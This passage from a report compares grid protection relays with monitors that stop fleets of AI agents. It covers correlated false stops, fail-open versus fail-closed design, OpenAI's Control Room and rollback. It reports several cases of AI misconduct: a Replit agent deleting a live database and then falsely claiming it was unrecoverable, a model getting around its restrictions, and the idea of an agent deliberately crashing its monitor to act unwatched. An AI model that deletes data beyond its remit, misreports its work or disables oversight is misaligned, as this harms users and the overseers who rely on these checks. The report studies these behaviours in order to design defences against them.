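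A conflicting standard helps to explain how plants with different owners came to have the same unsuitable settings. Solar plants had to use safety-certified inverters, and the certification tests followed a standard for small generators on local networks. That standard was meant to make those generators disconnect during disturbances, largely so that they would not keep a cut-off section of the network running on their own. Manufacturers used the same defaults for large plants on the main grid.

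### NERC's alert of May 2026

Data centres have had no comparable rule. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, about the risks from data centres, cryptocurrency mines and similar loads. It was NERC's third Level 3 alert ever, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC had seen large loads drop off within seconds, too fast for operators to respond (NERC, *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*, 2026).

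The alert sets out seven "essential actions" for the companies that plan, own and operate the grid, not the data centres. According to EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*, the actions cover how those companies model, study, commission, monitor, protect and operate such loads. The article also reports that responses to a milder alert in 2025 showed most of the companies lacked adequate processes for this.

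In its update, NERC says companies "must implement" the actions. But the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) that the actions are not mandatory and that NERC cannot penalise a company for ignoring them. Companies did have to answer 33 questions by 3 August. The 3,800-megawatt loss in Virginia came 12 days before that deadline.

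On 16 July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for these loads and to submit the first by the end of the year. PJM does not expect the ride-through requirements until 2027. If that is right, data centres will have gone about three years without such requirements since the first large loss of load in Virginia.

### A hundred stops in one minute

Suppose one monitor model, with one threshold, watches all 1,000 agents in the example fleet. At the middle setting it makes 1,000 false stops a day, or 0.69 a minute. If these errors are independent, the number in any given minute follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly *k* is

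*e*^(−0.69) × 0.69^*k* / *k*!

| False stops in the same minute | How often, if independent |
|---|---|
| 5 or more | About once a day |
| 10 or more | About once in 500 years |
| 100 or more | Less than one minute in 10^170 |

The universe is less than 10^16 minutes old, so independent errors will never produce 100 false stops in one minute.

Now suppose the company updates the monitor, and the new version mistakes a common action, such as saving a file to the company's own backup folder, for data theft. If that action makes up 15% of what agents do, the fleet does it about 104 times a minute, and the monitor makes that many false stops in the first minute after the update. Each stopped agent then waits at least half an hour for a review.

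| Share of actions misread | Extra stops in the first minute | Agents stopped after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 21 |
| 1% | 7 | 189 |
| 5% | 35 | 656 |
| 15% | 104 | 966 |

An outside event could stop the whole fleet even faster. If a web service that every agent uses changed an error message, and the monitor misclassified the new message as an attack, every agent could stop in about a minute and a half, even if nobody had changed the monitor.

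One such half hour a year would barely change the usual measure of accuracy. It would add 966 false stops to the 365,000 in a normal year, an increase of less than 0.3%, so the company would still report a false-stop rate of 0.1% even though nearly all of its agents had been out of service at once.

A monitor that reads context responds less uniformly than an inverter, and it might allow many of the actions it would otherwise misread because the rest of the session looks harmless. That would reduce the number of false stops but would not make the errors independent. If the new version flagged the backup action only three times in ten, it would still make about 31 false stops in the first minute.

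Ten stops in a minute would therefore be a good trigger for an alarm, because chance would almost never produce that many. Either a faulty update or a real attack that reached many agents at once could set it off. The alarm should page a person, who can check what the stopped agents have in common.

### Correlated errors between language models

Basing the company's monitors on several language models helps avoid shared errors only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. With four options, two models guessing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. The study found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between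 models that were individually more accurate.

A shared wrong answer may sometimes mean only that one option was more tempting than the others, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure ignores this. Answering questions also differs from watching agents, so the results do not give a rate of shared false alarms for the example fleet.

The link between accuracy and shared errors matters most to a company planning to upgrade its models. In the earlier voting example, each monitor raised 1,000 false alarms a day, and all the monitors shared 100 of them. If better models halve the error rate but share a fifth of their false alarms, each monitor raises 500 a day, and 100 are still shared. The upgrade would halve each monitor's false alarms, but the same number would get past a vote.

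A monitor built from the same model as the agent it watches shares its developer and base, so the study gives reason to expect their errors to be highly correlated. The greater danger here is that the monitor fails to stop an action it should. If the agent wrongly believes the user agreed to a deletion, the monitor may make the same mistake. Most of the misses Anthropic examined in auto mode were of this kind, which is consistent with a shared error but could also mean that consent is hard for any model to judge.

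Copies of a single monitor have the same weights, instructions and threshold, so apart from any randomness in how they produce answers, they will all make the same mistake about the same action.

### Staged updates

The company can limit the damage from a faulty update by giving it to a few agents before the rest. This might have contained the CrowdStrike security update of July 2024. If the new monitor first watches 10 agents and misreads 15% of their actions, it will stop about seven of them within ten minutes. Normally the chance of any false stop among 10 agents in that time is about 7%, so the company could spot the fault and withdraw the update, losing half an hour of work from about seven agents instead of 966.

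Errors about rarer actions take longer to appear. Misreading 0.1% of actions would raise false stops among the 10 agents from 10 a day to 20, which staff would probably notice within a day or two. But if the new version misreads an action used only to close the monthly accounts, a trial in the middle of the month would miss the error. The company could also run the new version on a sample of last month's actions, without letting it stop anything, and see where its verdicts differ from the old version's. At 20% overhead, checking 300,000 of the month's 30 million actions would take as much computing as 60 agents use in a day.

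If the fleet uses two-of-three voting, the company should update one monitor at a time. A new version that misreads the backup action would then stop an agent only when one of the other two monitors also flagged the action. If the monitors' errors were independent, these stops would happen about 0.2 times a minute instead of 104.

Changes to the agents also need to be rolled out in stages, because a new tool can make all 1,000 agents start doing something that an unchanged monitor has never encountered.

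Staging leaves most of the fleet on the old version for longer, which is a problem if the update fixes a weakness that attackers are already using. In that case the company might reasonably shorten the trial to ten minutes, which is long enough to catch the worst errors.

### Different thresholds

Giving agents different thresholds to keep them from stopping together can make the monitor less accurate. Suppose half the fleet has a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average and the other half has one of 3.72. Using the rates in the earlier table, the monitor would make 5,050 false stops a day and catch 8.6 harmful actions. With every agent at 3.09, it would make 1,000 false stops and catch 9.0 harmful actions. The mixed fleet has more false stops because the half with the lower threshold adds far more than the other half avoids.

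A smaller difference between thresholds reduces accuracy much less. With thresholds of 2.9 and 3.3, false stops rise to about 1,170 and catches fall slightly, to 8.9. But these thresholds protect the fleet only against misread actions that score between 2.9 and 3.3. An action that scores 3.5 would still stop every agent that took it.

Using monitors from different developers would help more. If two monitors each watched half of the fleet's 1,000 agents, a faulty update to one could stop at most 500. The company would have to test and maintain both monitors, and would probably see faulty updates twice as often. This is worthwhile only if losing 1,000 agents at once is more than twice as bad as losing 500, which it usually would be when the remaining agents have to pick up urgent work.

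### A band in which monitors must not act

The company could also write its own ride-through rule, listing common and easily reversible actions for which no monitor may stop an agent by itself. The list could include saving a file to the company's backup folder and running software tests. A monitor could still alert a person about these actions. Claude Code's auto mode already does something similar, since its classifier does not check some file operations.

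The grid's experience suggests that the rule should forbid pausing and throttling as well as stopping, because inverter owners treated a pause as something the standard allowed. For actions outside the list, the rule should say that a monitor may, but need not, stop the agent. The list should also cover everything agents normally do at their busiest, since a band offers little protection if ordinary operation reaches its edge, as it did in Spain.

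Ordinary software outside the monitor model should enforce the list. If the model checked whether an action was on the list, the faulty update that caused it to mistake a backup for data theft could also prevent it from recognizing the action as a backup. The software would need to check the file's real destination, because an agent could give an outside server the name of the backup folder.

A harmful agent could still do damage using only permitted actions, for example by filling the backup folder with corrupted files. The company should keep the list of permitted actions short and limit how often an agent may take each one before the exemption ends. Each agent should have its own limit, because a shared limit would end the exemption for all 1,000 agents at the same moment, and the monitor could then stop them all at once.

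## What happens when the monitor itself breaks down

A faulty update can make a monitor stop the wrong agents. It can also crash the monitor, which then gives no verdicts at all. A monitor fails closed if its breakdown blocks the agents, and fails open if they carry on unwatched. (The words have the opposite sense for a circuit breaker, because current flows through a closed breaker and not through an open one.)

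### Line breakers and nuclear reactors

Most breakers on high-voltage lines need electricity to trip. A latch holds back a charged spring until the relay sends current from the substation's battery through a coil, and the spring then pulls the contacts apart. If the battery is dead, the line stays in service without local protection. Line protection therefore fails open in the sense used for monitors, meaning that the activity continues unchecked when the monitor breaks down.

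By contrast, the shutdown system in a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type of nuclear reactor, fails closed, meaning that a power failure shuts the reactor down. Electromagnets hold control rods above the core. When the shutdown system cuts the current to the magnets, the rods fall into the core within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction. A power failure also cuts this current, so the rods fall in the same way.

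Grid engineers had good reason to avoid the reactor's design, because one battery often serves a whole substation. If the breakers needed its current to stay closed, a single blown fuse could disconnect ten healthy lines at once, and operators normally plan for losing only one. In the design they chose, a dead battery does no immediate harm. If a fault occurs before someone fixes the battery, relays at other substations can usually clear the fault within about a second. Owners also put alarms on the battery, and many relays pass a small current through the trip coil to check that the circuit is intact.

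A reactor has no distant backup that can insert its control rods, and a chain reaction that continues when it should stop can melt the fuel. A needless shutdown costs the owner electricity sales, but the grid's reserves can usually replace the lost power. Designers still try to avoid needless shutdowns. Many reactors have four sets of sensors and shut down when any two send a shutdown signal. A set that loses power counts as sending that signal, so one such failure doesn't stop the reactor, but a signal from any of the other three sets then will.

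Shutting down a reactor is not completely safe either, since the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake, but three melted down after the tsunami disabled their cooling. Stopping an AI agent halfway through a database move can also cause problems, so before relying on failing closed, a company should check that its agents can be stopped safely.

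### When a breaker ignores its order

A relay can work correctly and still fail to clear a fault if the breaker sticks. Breaker-failure protection, the 150-millisecond timer from the earlier example, covers this case by tripping the neighbouring breakers if current is still flowing when the timer runs out.

A healthy breaker needs about 50 milliseconds of the 150-millisecond wait to open, and the current detector might need another 20 to register that the current has stopped, which leaves a margin of 80 milliseconds. During the wait, many schemes send the stuck breaker a second signal to open through a separate coil. They usually measure current instead of relying on the breaker's own position indicator, since a broken mechanism can make the indicator wrong as well.

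A company could protect its stop orders in the same way. When the automatic shutdown did not fire in September 2026, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the agent (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). A timer that started with the alert and escalated automatically could have cut that to minutes. If nothing sent the stop order, a timer that started with that order, as the grid's does, would never have run.

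In the example fleet, ten seconds without an action after a stop order would be weak evidence that an agent had stopped, because each agent acts only about every 86 seconds. The company should check whether the agent's model is still producing text, which is closer to measuring current. If it is, the company could cut off the agent's access to the model, and shut down the agent's computer only if that fails.

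The order of these steps matters a lot. Suppose each team of 20 agents shares a computer and the ordinary stop fails 1% of the time. If the company shut down the computer immediately after each failed stop, the fleet's 1,009 daily stops would lead to about ten shutdowns, which would halt about 190 agents that nobody meant to stop.

### The cost of each choice in the example fleet

A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is down for 8.8 hours a year. Failing closed halts all 1,000 agents for that time and delays about 365,000 actions. Failing open leaves about four harmful actions a year unmonitored. A working monitor would have caught 90% of those, so failing open lets through about 3.3 more harmful actions a year. The monitor already misses about 365 a year while working, so failing open would raise the total by less than 1%.

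A half-hour false stop cost $5 in the earlier example, so suppose an agent's work is worth $10 an hour. Failing closed would cost about $88,000 a year, or $27,000 for each harmful action it prevents. If the average harmful action does less damage than that, the company should fail open.

This assumes that the monitor breaks down at random, but an intruder or an agent might crash it on purpose. Suppose 1% of the fleet's 3,650 harmful actions a year came from an intruder or agent that had crashed the monitor first. About 36 more would go unwatched, ten times as many as in random breakdowns, and they would probably be worse than average because they were planned. Failing closed would prevent these unwatched actions, but it would also let anyone who can crash the monitor halt the whole fleet.

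The length of each breakdown matters too. If the 8.8 hours were spread over 526 separate minutes, failing closed would be barely noticeable, provided the agents did not flood the monitor with repeated requests each time it returned. A single 8.8-hour breakdown would waste a full working day. It could also destroy work, because the orchestrators in the earlier example stop any agent that has been silent for 35 minutes unless the orchestrators receive a hold message like the approval gate's.

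### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI decided to fail closed for its research. In November 2026 it announced Control Room, a central system that tracks research jobs and can stop them. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter plus vite* (Olivier, 2026) presents it as a response to incidents in which a model got around its restrictions and an alert did not trigger the expected stop.

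The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how a stop works:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model being trained. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
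4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

In OpenAI's August account, staff carried out the pause. If monitoring models can now pause jobs themselves, the setup is much closer to a relay and breaker, and the grid's history of needless trips applies more directly.

The process takes up to 35 seconds because the software caches recent permissions instead of checking with Control Room every time. An agent in the example fleet would take only 0.4 actions in that time on average. OpenAI wants to make stops immediate, but the cache presumably also lets research continue when Control Room fails for a few seconds. Without it, even a brief interruption might halt every job.

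If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is restored. A job needs continuing permission to run, much as a reactor's control rods need constant current to stay up. An agent that disabled Control Room would therefore cut off its own output. 凤凰网 reports that this rule covers all research on OpenAI's most capable models and that the company is extending it to other research.

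The rule leaves at least two gaps. Control Room can stop a job only if it receives an order, so if the monitoring model crashes or misses an attack, the job would keep running unless another safeguard detected the model's silence. Refusing further output also does not undo what an agent has already done. For example, a program that the agent started to copy data to an outside server may keep running after the model stops.

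The drawback is that one fault in Control Room can halt all of OpenAI's frontier research. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes a smaller failure of a similar kind. In July 2025, the company made a faulty code change to a cluster of computers that mainly managed low-priority jobs but also managed some of the models serving customers. One model's success rate fell for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search feature had far more errors for about 35. Control Room is a different system, but the incident illustrates how a fault in central control can spread to work unrelated to the original change.

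Failing closed still seems right for this research because a delayed experiment can usually resume, while an agent that escapes during training could do irreversible damage. Public services such as ChatGPT run on a separate system with its own way to take models offline, so a Control Room failure should not cut off customers. The case for failing closed would be weaker if hospitals or banks depended on the jobs the Control Room controls.

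### Three crashes caused by bad data

Running two copies of a monitor helps only if they break down separately. If each copy is down 0.1% of the time and their breakdowns are independent, both are down together for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of each copy's downtime has a shared cause, that rises to about 53 minutes. In each of three well-known software failures, the shared cause was bad data that a company sent to a protective program on a great many machines. Every copy that used the data failed in the same way.

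CrowdStrike makes security software that looks for signs of attack on its customers' computers. In February 2024 it added a new type of detection rule. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), this rule type was defined with 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had no effect for five months because every rule of this type, in tests and in use, accepted anything in the 21st field. On 19 July a new rule required a particular value there, and the software crashed Windows when it tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's separate program for checking new rules had approved this one because it was also written for 21 inputs.

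The update crashed about 8.5 million computers by Microsoft's estimate, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that they went into reboot loops. The software loads early in startup to catch malware that also starts early, which probably explains why restarting a computer often crashed it again. Ten days later, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows installations online was back to about 99% of its previous level.

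Google's failure involved Service Control, a program that checks requests to Google Cloud against customers' quotas and other policies. On 29 May 2025, according to Google's report as reposted by Ventrata, Google added a new quota check and released it region by region. The gradual release did not expose the bug because the faulty code would run only after a particular kind of policy change. That change came on 12 June and contained blank fields. It was not released in stages as the code had been. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that the data spread worldwide within seconds and put Service Control into a crash loop.

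The incident lasted 7 hours 27 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025). Many services rejected requests, but Google said existing streaming and infrastructure resources were not directly affected (BTW Media). Servers that customers were already using could keep running, as they did in Amazon's outage that October.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model reads the features it should examine from a file that Cloudflare regenerates every five minutes and sends to its whole network. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates. The software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60 (Cloudflare, 2025). The new file exceeded the limit, which crashed the program that handles web traffic. Visitors to many websites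 saw error pages for about three hours.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of that program to a new one, and both failed. The new version returned errors, while the old one kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as coming from a bot. Customers who blocked bots therefore blocked many real visitors, while customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. A broken monitor that still gives answers can be harder to detect than one that crashes. If the default score had marked every visitor as human, the old version would have failed open.

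All three programs blocked work because of errors their programmers had not handled properly, not because anyone had decided they should fail closed. OpenAI did decide that Control Room should fail closed, and can prepare for the consequences. But Control Room could still fail in an unplanned way, such as by wrongly signaling to the software that a stopped job has permission to run.

These outages became famous because they interrupted work for so many people, so they are not good evidence that failing closed is usually worse. A security program that failed open might let attacks through for hours without anyone outside the company hearing about it. During the Cloudflare outage, for example, the company's email security service lost access to a source of information about senders and became less accurate at detecting spam, but mail kept flowing. Cloudflare found no critical effect on customers.

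### Keeping the old version and the off switch

The companies' remedies make monitor breakdowns less frequent. CrowdStrike added a check that stops its software from reading past the last value, and now releases new rules in stages. Cloudflare plans to inspect its own data files as strictly as files from customers. Its engineers ended the outage by restoring an earlier version of the feature file. A monitor could do this automatically by testing each new file and keeping the old one if the test fails. The company would then have a slightly outdated monitor instead of having to either block its agents or let them run unwatched.

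An AI monitor's settings need the same tests, although a company may regard changes to them as minor edits. Security companies have reason to hurry, since attackers change their methods quickly, but rushed protective changes can cause outages too. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the first outage, configuration changes meant to guard against a newly found vulnerability caused another Cloudflare outage, which lasted about 25 minutes.

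People also need a way to switch off or bypass a broken monitor without relying on the monitor itself. During the November outage, most customers could not log in to the dashboard where they manage their Cloudflare settings, because the login page used Cloudflare's test for whether a visitor is human, which had also failed. If the example fleet's staff had to approve the bypass through an agent, a monitor that had blocked every agent would also block the bypass.

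Any bypass should expire automatically. Krebs on Security (2025) suggested that companies review what they had changed to get around Cloudflare, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices and whether temporary changes had become permanent. These were questions to investigate, not findings, but the risk is plausible. When a monitor fails closed and blocks everyone for hours, people have a strong reason to find a way around it, and some workarounds may stay open after it recovers.

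### Choosing by type of action

As with voting, the company can use different rules for different actions. lzwjava's AI-generated summary, *Major Google Cloud Platform Outage*, says Google promised to split Service Control into separate parts that can fail open. Failing open makes sense for quotas, because a customer who exceeds one for a few hours does little harm. It would be dangerous for a check on whether the customer has permission to make the request.

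The same comparison works for agents. For one type of action, let *h* be the share that is harmful, *d* the probability that a working monitor would stop a harmful one, *M* the average harm and *D* the cost of delaying one action. The monitor should fail closed for that type if

*hdM* > *D*

At $10 an hour and 86 seconds per action, *D* is about 24 cents. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is harmful and loses $20,000 that the company can't recover. With *d* at 0.9, letting payments through unwatched costs an average of $1.80 each, which is more than *D*, so the monitor should fail closed. If one in 100,000 file reads is harmful and does $500 of damage, the average cost is less than half a cent, and the monitor should fail open.

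The company should then check whether each action would still pass the test if someone crashed the monitor on purpose, because *h* could be far higher during that breakdown. Reading files would still pass until about one read in 1,900 was harmful, more than 50 times the assumed rate. An action that barely passes at the normal rate should fail closed.

Reversibility enters the formula through *M*. If staff can easily undo an action, its average harm is low, and the company can sometimes make an action reversible instead of blocking it:

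| Action | While the monitor is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading project files | Allow | It changes nothing |
| Saving to the company's backup folder | Allow, up to a limit | Staff can restore the earlier version |
| Deleting files | Move them to a holding folder | Staff can put them back |
| Sending data outside the company | Refuse | Nobody can recall it |
| Making a payment | Refuse unless a person approves it | The money may be gone for good |

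The rows depend on each other. Reading a confidential file does little damage as long as the agent can't send the contents anywhere, so the company can allow reading during a breakdown, but only if sending fails closed. When the monitor returns, it should review what each agent read during the breakdown before letting that agent send anything. Password files should stay blocked, because an agent could use a password to get around the other restrictions.

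Software outside the monitor has to apply these rules, since a crashed monitor can't. In the example fleet, the program that carries out the agents' actions could do this. If the monitor doesn't respond in time, the program looks up the type of action and allows or refuses it. It should do the same if the monitor suddenly gives every action an identical score, as Cloudflare's old version did.

Failing closed for only a few types of action can also halt work that doesn't involve those actions. If 2% of the fleet's actions are payments, a one-hour breakdown blocks about 830 of nearly 42,000 actions. But if each agent waits when it reaches a payment, 57% of the agents will be stuck by the end of the hour, and almost all of them will be stuck after 8.8 hours. Agents should therefore be able to set a blocked payment aside and continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

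## Throttling, partial stops and restarting

A relay can only trip its breaker or leave it closed. But a grid has thousands of breakers, so its designers can disconnect a few customers, see whether that is enough, and disconnect more if it isn't. They can also reconnect equipment automatically once a fault has passed. A company with many agents has similar choices, but stopping an agent can leave its job half done.

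### Load shedding

When demand exceeds generation, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. If it falls too far, power plants disconnect to avoid damage and the whole grid can collapse. Load shedding disconnects some customers automatically so that the rest keep their supply.

Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz, and its operator normally has to keep it between 49.5 and 50.5. If frequency falls to 48.8, relays on the local networks begin to disconnect customers, in up to nine stages. The Grid Code, the industry's technical rulebook, sets these stages for England and Wales:

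| Frequency | Share of demand disconnected | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 48.8 Hz | 5% | 5% |
| 48.75 Hz | 5% | 10% |
| 48.7 Hz | 10% | 20% |
| 48.6 Hz | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| 48.5 Hz | 7.5% | 35% |
| 48.4 Hz | 7.5% | 42.5% |
| 48.2 Hz | 7.5% | 50% |
| 48.0 Hz | 5% | 55% |
| 47.8 Hz | 5% | 60% |

Nobody knows in advance how large a shortage will be. Disconnecting 60% of demand to correct a 4% shortage would leave far too much generation, and the surplus could raise frequency enough to trip power plants. When relays disconnect demand in stages, they disconnect more only if frequency keeps falling.

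### Automatic reclosing

Engineers usually estimate that 70% to 90% of short circuits on overhead lines are temporary. Once the breakers cut the current, the arc from a lightning strike goes out and the air insulates again. Many lines therefore have automatic reclosing, which closes the breakers again after a set wait. If the fault is still there, the relays trip the line again. After a set number of failed attempts, the equipment locks out and the line stays dead until a person has investigated. High-voltage lines often get one attempt, and local lines up to three or four.

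Suppose 80 of every 100 faults are temporary and the equipment tries once to reconnect each line. Eighty lines return to service within seconds, and the other 20 short-circuit a second time before they lock out. More attempts might recover a few of the 20, but each failed attempt disturbs the grid again. In Northern Virginia in July 2024, attempts to reconnect a permanently damaged line caused most of the voltage dips that equipment at the data centres counted.

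### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

Lightning tripped at least three British transmission lines on 9 August 2019. All three reclosed successfully, but the third strike still led to a blackout. The times below come from the *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by ESO, the company that balances Britain's grid. The total just before load shedding comes from the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, the energy regulator.

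| Time | Event | Generation lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 16:52:33 | Lightning strikes a line north of London, and relays clear the fault in 74 ms | |
| 16:52:33 | Small generators' own protection disconnects them (about 150 MW) | 150 MW |
| 16:52:33 to 16:52:34 | The Hornsea 1 wind farm loses 737 MW and a steam turbine at Little Barford power station trips (244 MW) | 1,131 MW |
| 16:52:34 | More small generators trip (about 350 MW) | 1,481 MW |
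| 16:52:53 | The struck line recloses | |
| 16:52:58 | Reserves halt the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz | |
| 16:53:31 | A gas turbine at Little Barford trips (210 MW) | 1,691 MW |
| 16:53:49 | Frequency falls below 48.8 Hz, and load shedding begins | At least 1,990 MW |
| 16:57:15 | Frequency returns to 50 Hz | |
| 17:37 | The last customers get their power back | |

The two large losses had separate causes. At Hornsea, the turbine controls reacted wrongly to the voltage disturbance. The manufacturer had written a software update that would have prevented this, and the owner had planned to install it a few days later. At Little Barford, three speed sensors on the steam turbine gave conflicting readings, so the control system shut the turbine down. Steam pressure then built up until one gas turbine tripped and staff shut down the other.

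The small generators had relays meant to detect when a local network was cut off from the main grid. One kind trips if the timing of the voltage wave jumps, and another if frequency changes faster than a set rate, which on older units was 0.125 hertz per second. A distant disturbance can trip either kind even when the local network is still connected.

A standard formula shows how close the grid was to that second limit. If a grid at frequency *f* loses an amount of generation *P*, frequency initially falls at a rate of

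*f P* / (2*E*)

where *E* is the energy stored in the spinning machines. ESO puts *E* at 210,000 megawatt-seconds that afternoon. Losing 1,131 megawatts gives a rate of 0.135 hertz per second, which is over the limit. The two large losses alone, 981 megawatts, give 0.117, which is under it. By this estimate, the first 150 megawatts of needless trips caused the next 350. Frequency doesn't fall evenly across a country, though, so some of the relays might have tripped anyway.

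ESO had kept enough reserve to replace 1,000 megawatts. Another 200 megawatts of small generators tripped when frequency fell to 49 hertz, some of them apparently using settings the rules no longer allowed. ESO could not explain the loss of a further 100 megawatts.

Only the first stage of load shedding acted, cutting off 892 megawatts of demand and 1.15 million customers. Frequency began to recover within a fifth of a second. But net demand on the main grid fell by only about 350 megawatts, or 39% of the amount disconnected. Ofgem infers that about 550 megawatts of small generation was lost at the same moment, probably because much of it shared local circuits with the disconnected customers. Some of the disconnected companies had contracts to supply reserve power.

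Some reconnections also went wrong. Two local networks began restoring customers before ESO told them to, because of how they had configured their systems. One had restored 69 megawatts of demand by 16:56, while frequency was still below normal. Ofgem says this could have jeopardised the recovery. Hornsea also started bringing turbines back without coordinating with ESO, which did not yet know the full extent of the losses.

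### Trains that needed a technician

The worst disruption was on the railways north of London, where the overhead lines stayed live throughout. Twenty-nine trains of two related types shut themselves down when the frequency fell below 49 hertz, though ESO's earlier report put the number at about 60. Their operator said it had ordered trains that could run briefly at 48.5 hertz, which would have been enough to keep them running.

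Whether a train could restart depended on its software version. The Register (2020), citing the rail regulator's findings, reports that the older version let drivers reset their trains, and seven did. The newer version put the other 22 into permanent lockout, which only a technician with a laptop could clear. The lockout was meant to keep drivers from sending current into damaged equipment, but nothing on these trains was damaged. The regulator found that the developers had apparently given no weight to how much disruption a lockout would cause after a rare dip in frequency.

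The stranded trains blocked the ones behind them. Two major London stations closed for several hours, and operators cancelled 371 services. The recovery times in this table come from ESO and from the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020):

| What had to recover | Time |
|---|---|
| Grid frequency | 5 minutes |
| A train its driver could reboot | About 10 minutes |
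| All disconnected electricity customers | 45 minutes |
| Rail services | Delays into Sunday 11 August |
| An oil refinery that shut itself down | Several weeks |

The blackout was on a Friday afternoon, and rail delays lasted at least 31 hours, more than 40 times as long as the longest power cut. The manufacturer has since worked on software that lets these trains reset without a technician.

A fleet of agents could have the same problem. Suppose a network fault lasting a few seconds makes a monitor stop all 1,000 agents in the example fleet, and each needs a five-minute review before it can restart. The reviews would take 83 hours of staff time, or most of a working day for the 11 reviewers in the earlier example. The company should require a person's approval to restart an agent when the monitor has evidence against that particular agent. When the evidence points to a shared disturbance,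 agents should restart automatically once the disturbance has passed.

### Graded stops for agents

A company can restrict an agent in several ways short of ending its session, and each can leave something unfinished:

| Action | What continues | What it may leave half done |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent down | Everything, at a lower rate | A login or reservation that expires before the agent returns to it |
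| Remove one permission | All other work | An order without its payment |
| Pause it and save its state | Nothing until it resumes | A plan based on facts that have since changed, or a locked file that other agents need |
| Stop it | Nothing the agent does itself | Half-written files, and programs the agent started that are still running |

Slowing an agent to a tenth of its usual speed for half an hour cuts its actions from about 21 to two. This loses nearly as much work as a pause and still allows two actions that might do harm, so it makes sense mainly where a pause would break something. Removing a permission is often better. If 2% of an agent's actions are payments, and the monitor suspects only the payments, removing permission to pay blocks all of them and doesn't affect the other 98% of its actions. The company should remove the permission from the whole team, because otherwise the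 agent could ask another agent to pay.

In a letter of 2 September, OpenAI told members of Congress that it was building "tiered responses for misalignment", with fully autonomous shutdown as the goal for severe cases (quoted in Goryachev, 2026, *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*). In the quoted passage, OpenAI does not say which problems would lead to which response.

The company could also copy load shedding when the fleet's monitor is overloaded. In the earlier example, an outage makes agents send 23.1 actions a second to a monitor that can review only 20. If the company pauses agents in steps of 5%, starting with the least urgent work, three steps bring the rate down to 19.6. But if each step achieved only 39% of the expected relief, as in Britain, the company would need seven steps, pausing 350 agents instead of 150. The steps could fall short if they paused agents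 that were repairing the outage, so the company should exempt those agents in advance.

### An agent stopped halfway through a transfer

Suppose an agent has to move $20,000 between the company's accounts at two banks, and does it in two actions, a withdrawal and a deposit. (Banks usually handle both halves of a transfer themselves, but agents do similar work across systems that share no records, such as cancelling one booking and making another.)

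1. The agent withdraws $20,000 from the first account.
2. The monitor wrongly flags the deposit and stops the agent. The money is now in neither account.
3. A replacement agent starts the task again, withdraws another $20,000 and deposits it.

The first account is down $40,000, but the second is up only $20,000. If 1% of the fleet's million daily actions were deposits of this kind, a monitor that wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless actions would interrupt 10 transfers a day, leaving $200,000 withdrawn but not deposited.

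The company can prevent the double withdrawal by giving each transfer a unique number before it starts, and having both banks ignore any repeated request with the same number. After a stop, a recovery program looks up the number at both banks:

| Withdrawal made? | Deposit made? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Cancels the transfer or starts it again |
| Yes | No | Makes the deposit or returns the money |
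| Yes | Yes | Marks the transfer as complete |

Ordinary software should do this cleanup because a stopped agent can't, and if the monitor was right to stop the agent, nobody should trust it with the money. In the middle case, the software should return the money if the transfer itself looks suspicious.

The monitor could avoid most of these interruptions by reviewing the withdrawal and deposit together before either happens. A false stop would then delay the transfer without leaving it half finished. If staff order a stop for some other reason while a transfer is under way, the software could allow a few seconds for the deposit to finish. This grace period needs to be short and fixed, or a harmful agent could keep delaying the stop by starting new transfers.

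### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and a rollback returns the system to it. Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code in September 2025. The software saves the code before the agent edits it, so the user can go back to an earlier version. These checkpoints don't cover files the agent changes through shell commands, so users still need ordinary backups.

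The agent may also misjudge whether a rollback is possible. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database and then wrongly reported that nobody could restore it. The customer tried a rollback anyway, and it worked.

Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely loses work. If a save takes as long as *C* actions, a stop comes every *M* actions on average, and the agent saves every *n* actions, the share of its time lost is about

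*C*/*n* + *n*/(2*M*)

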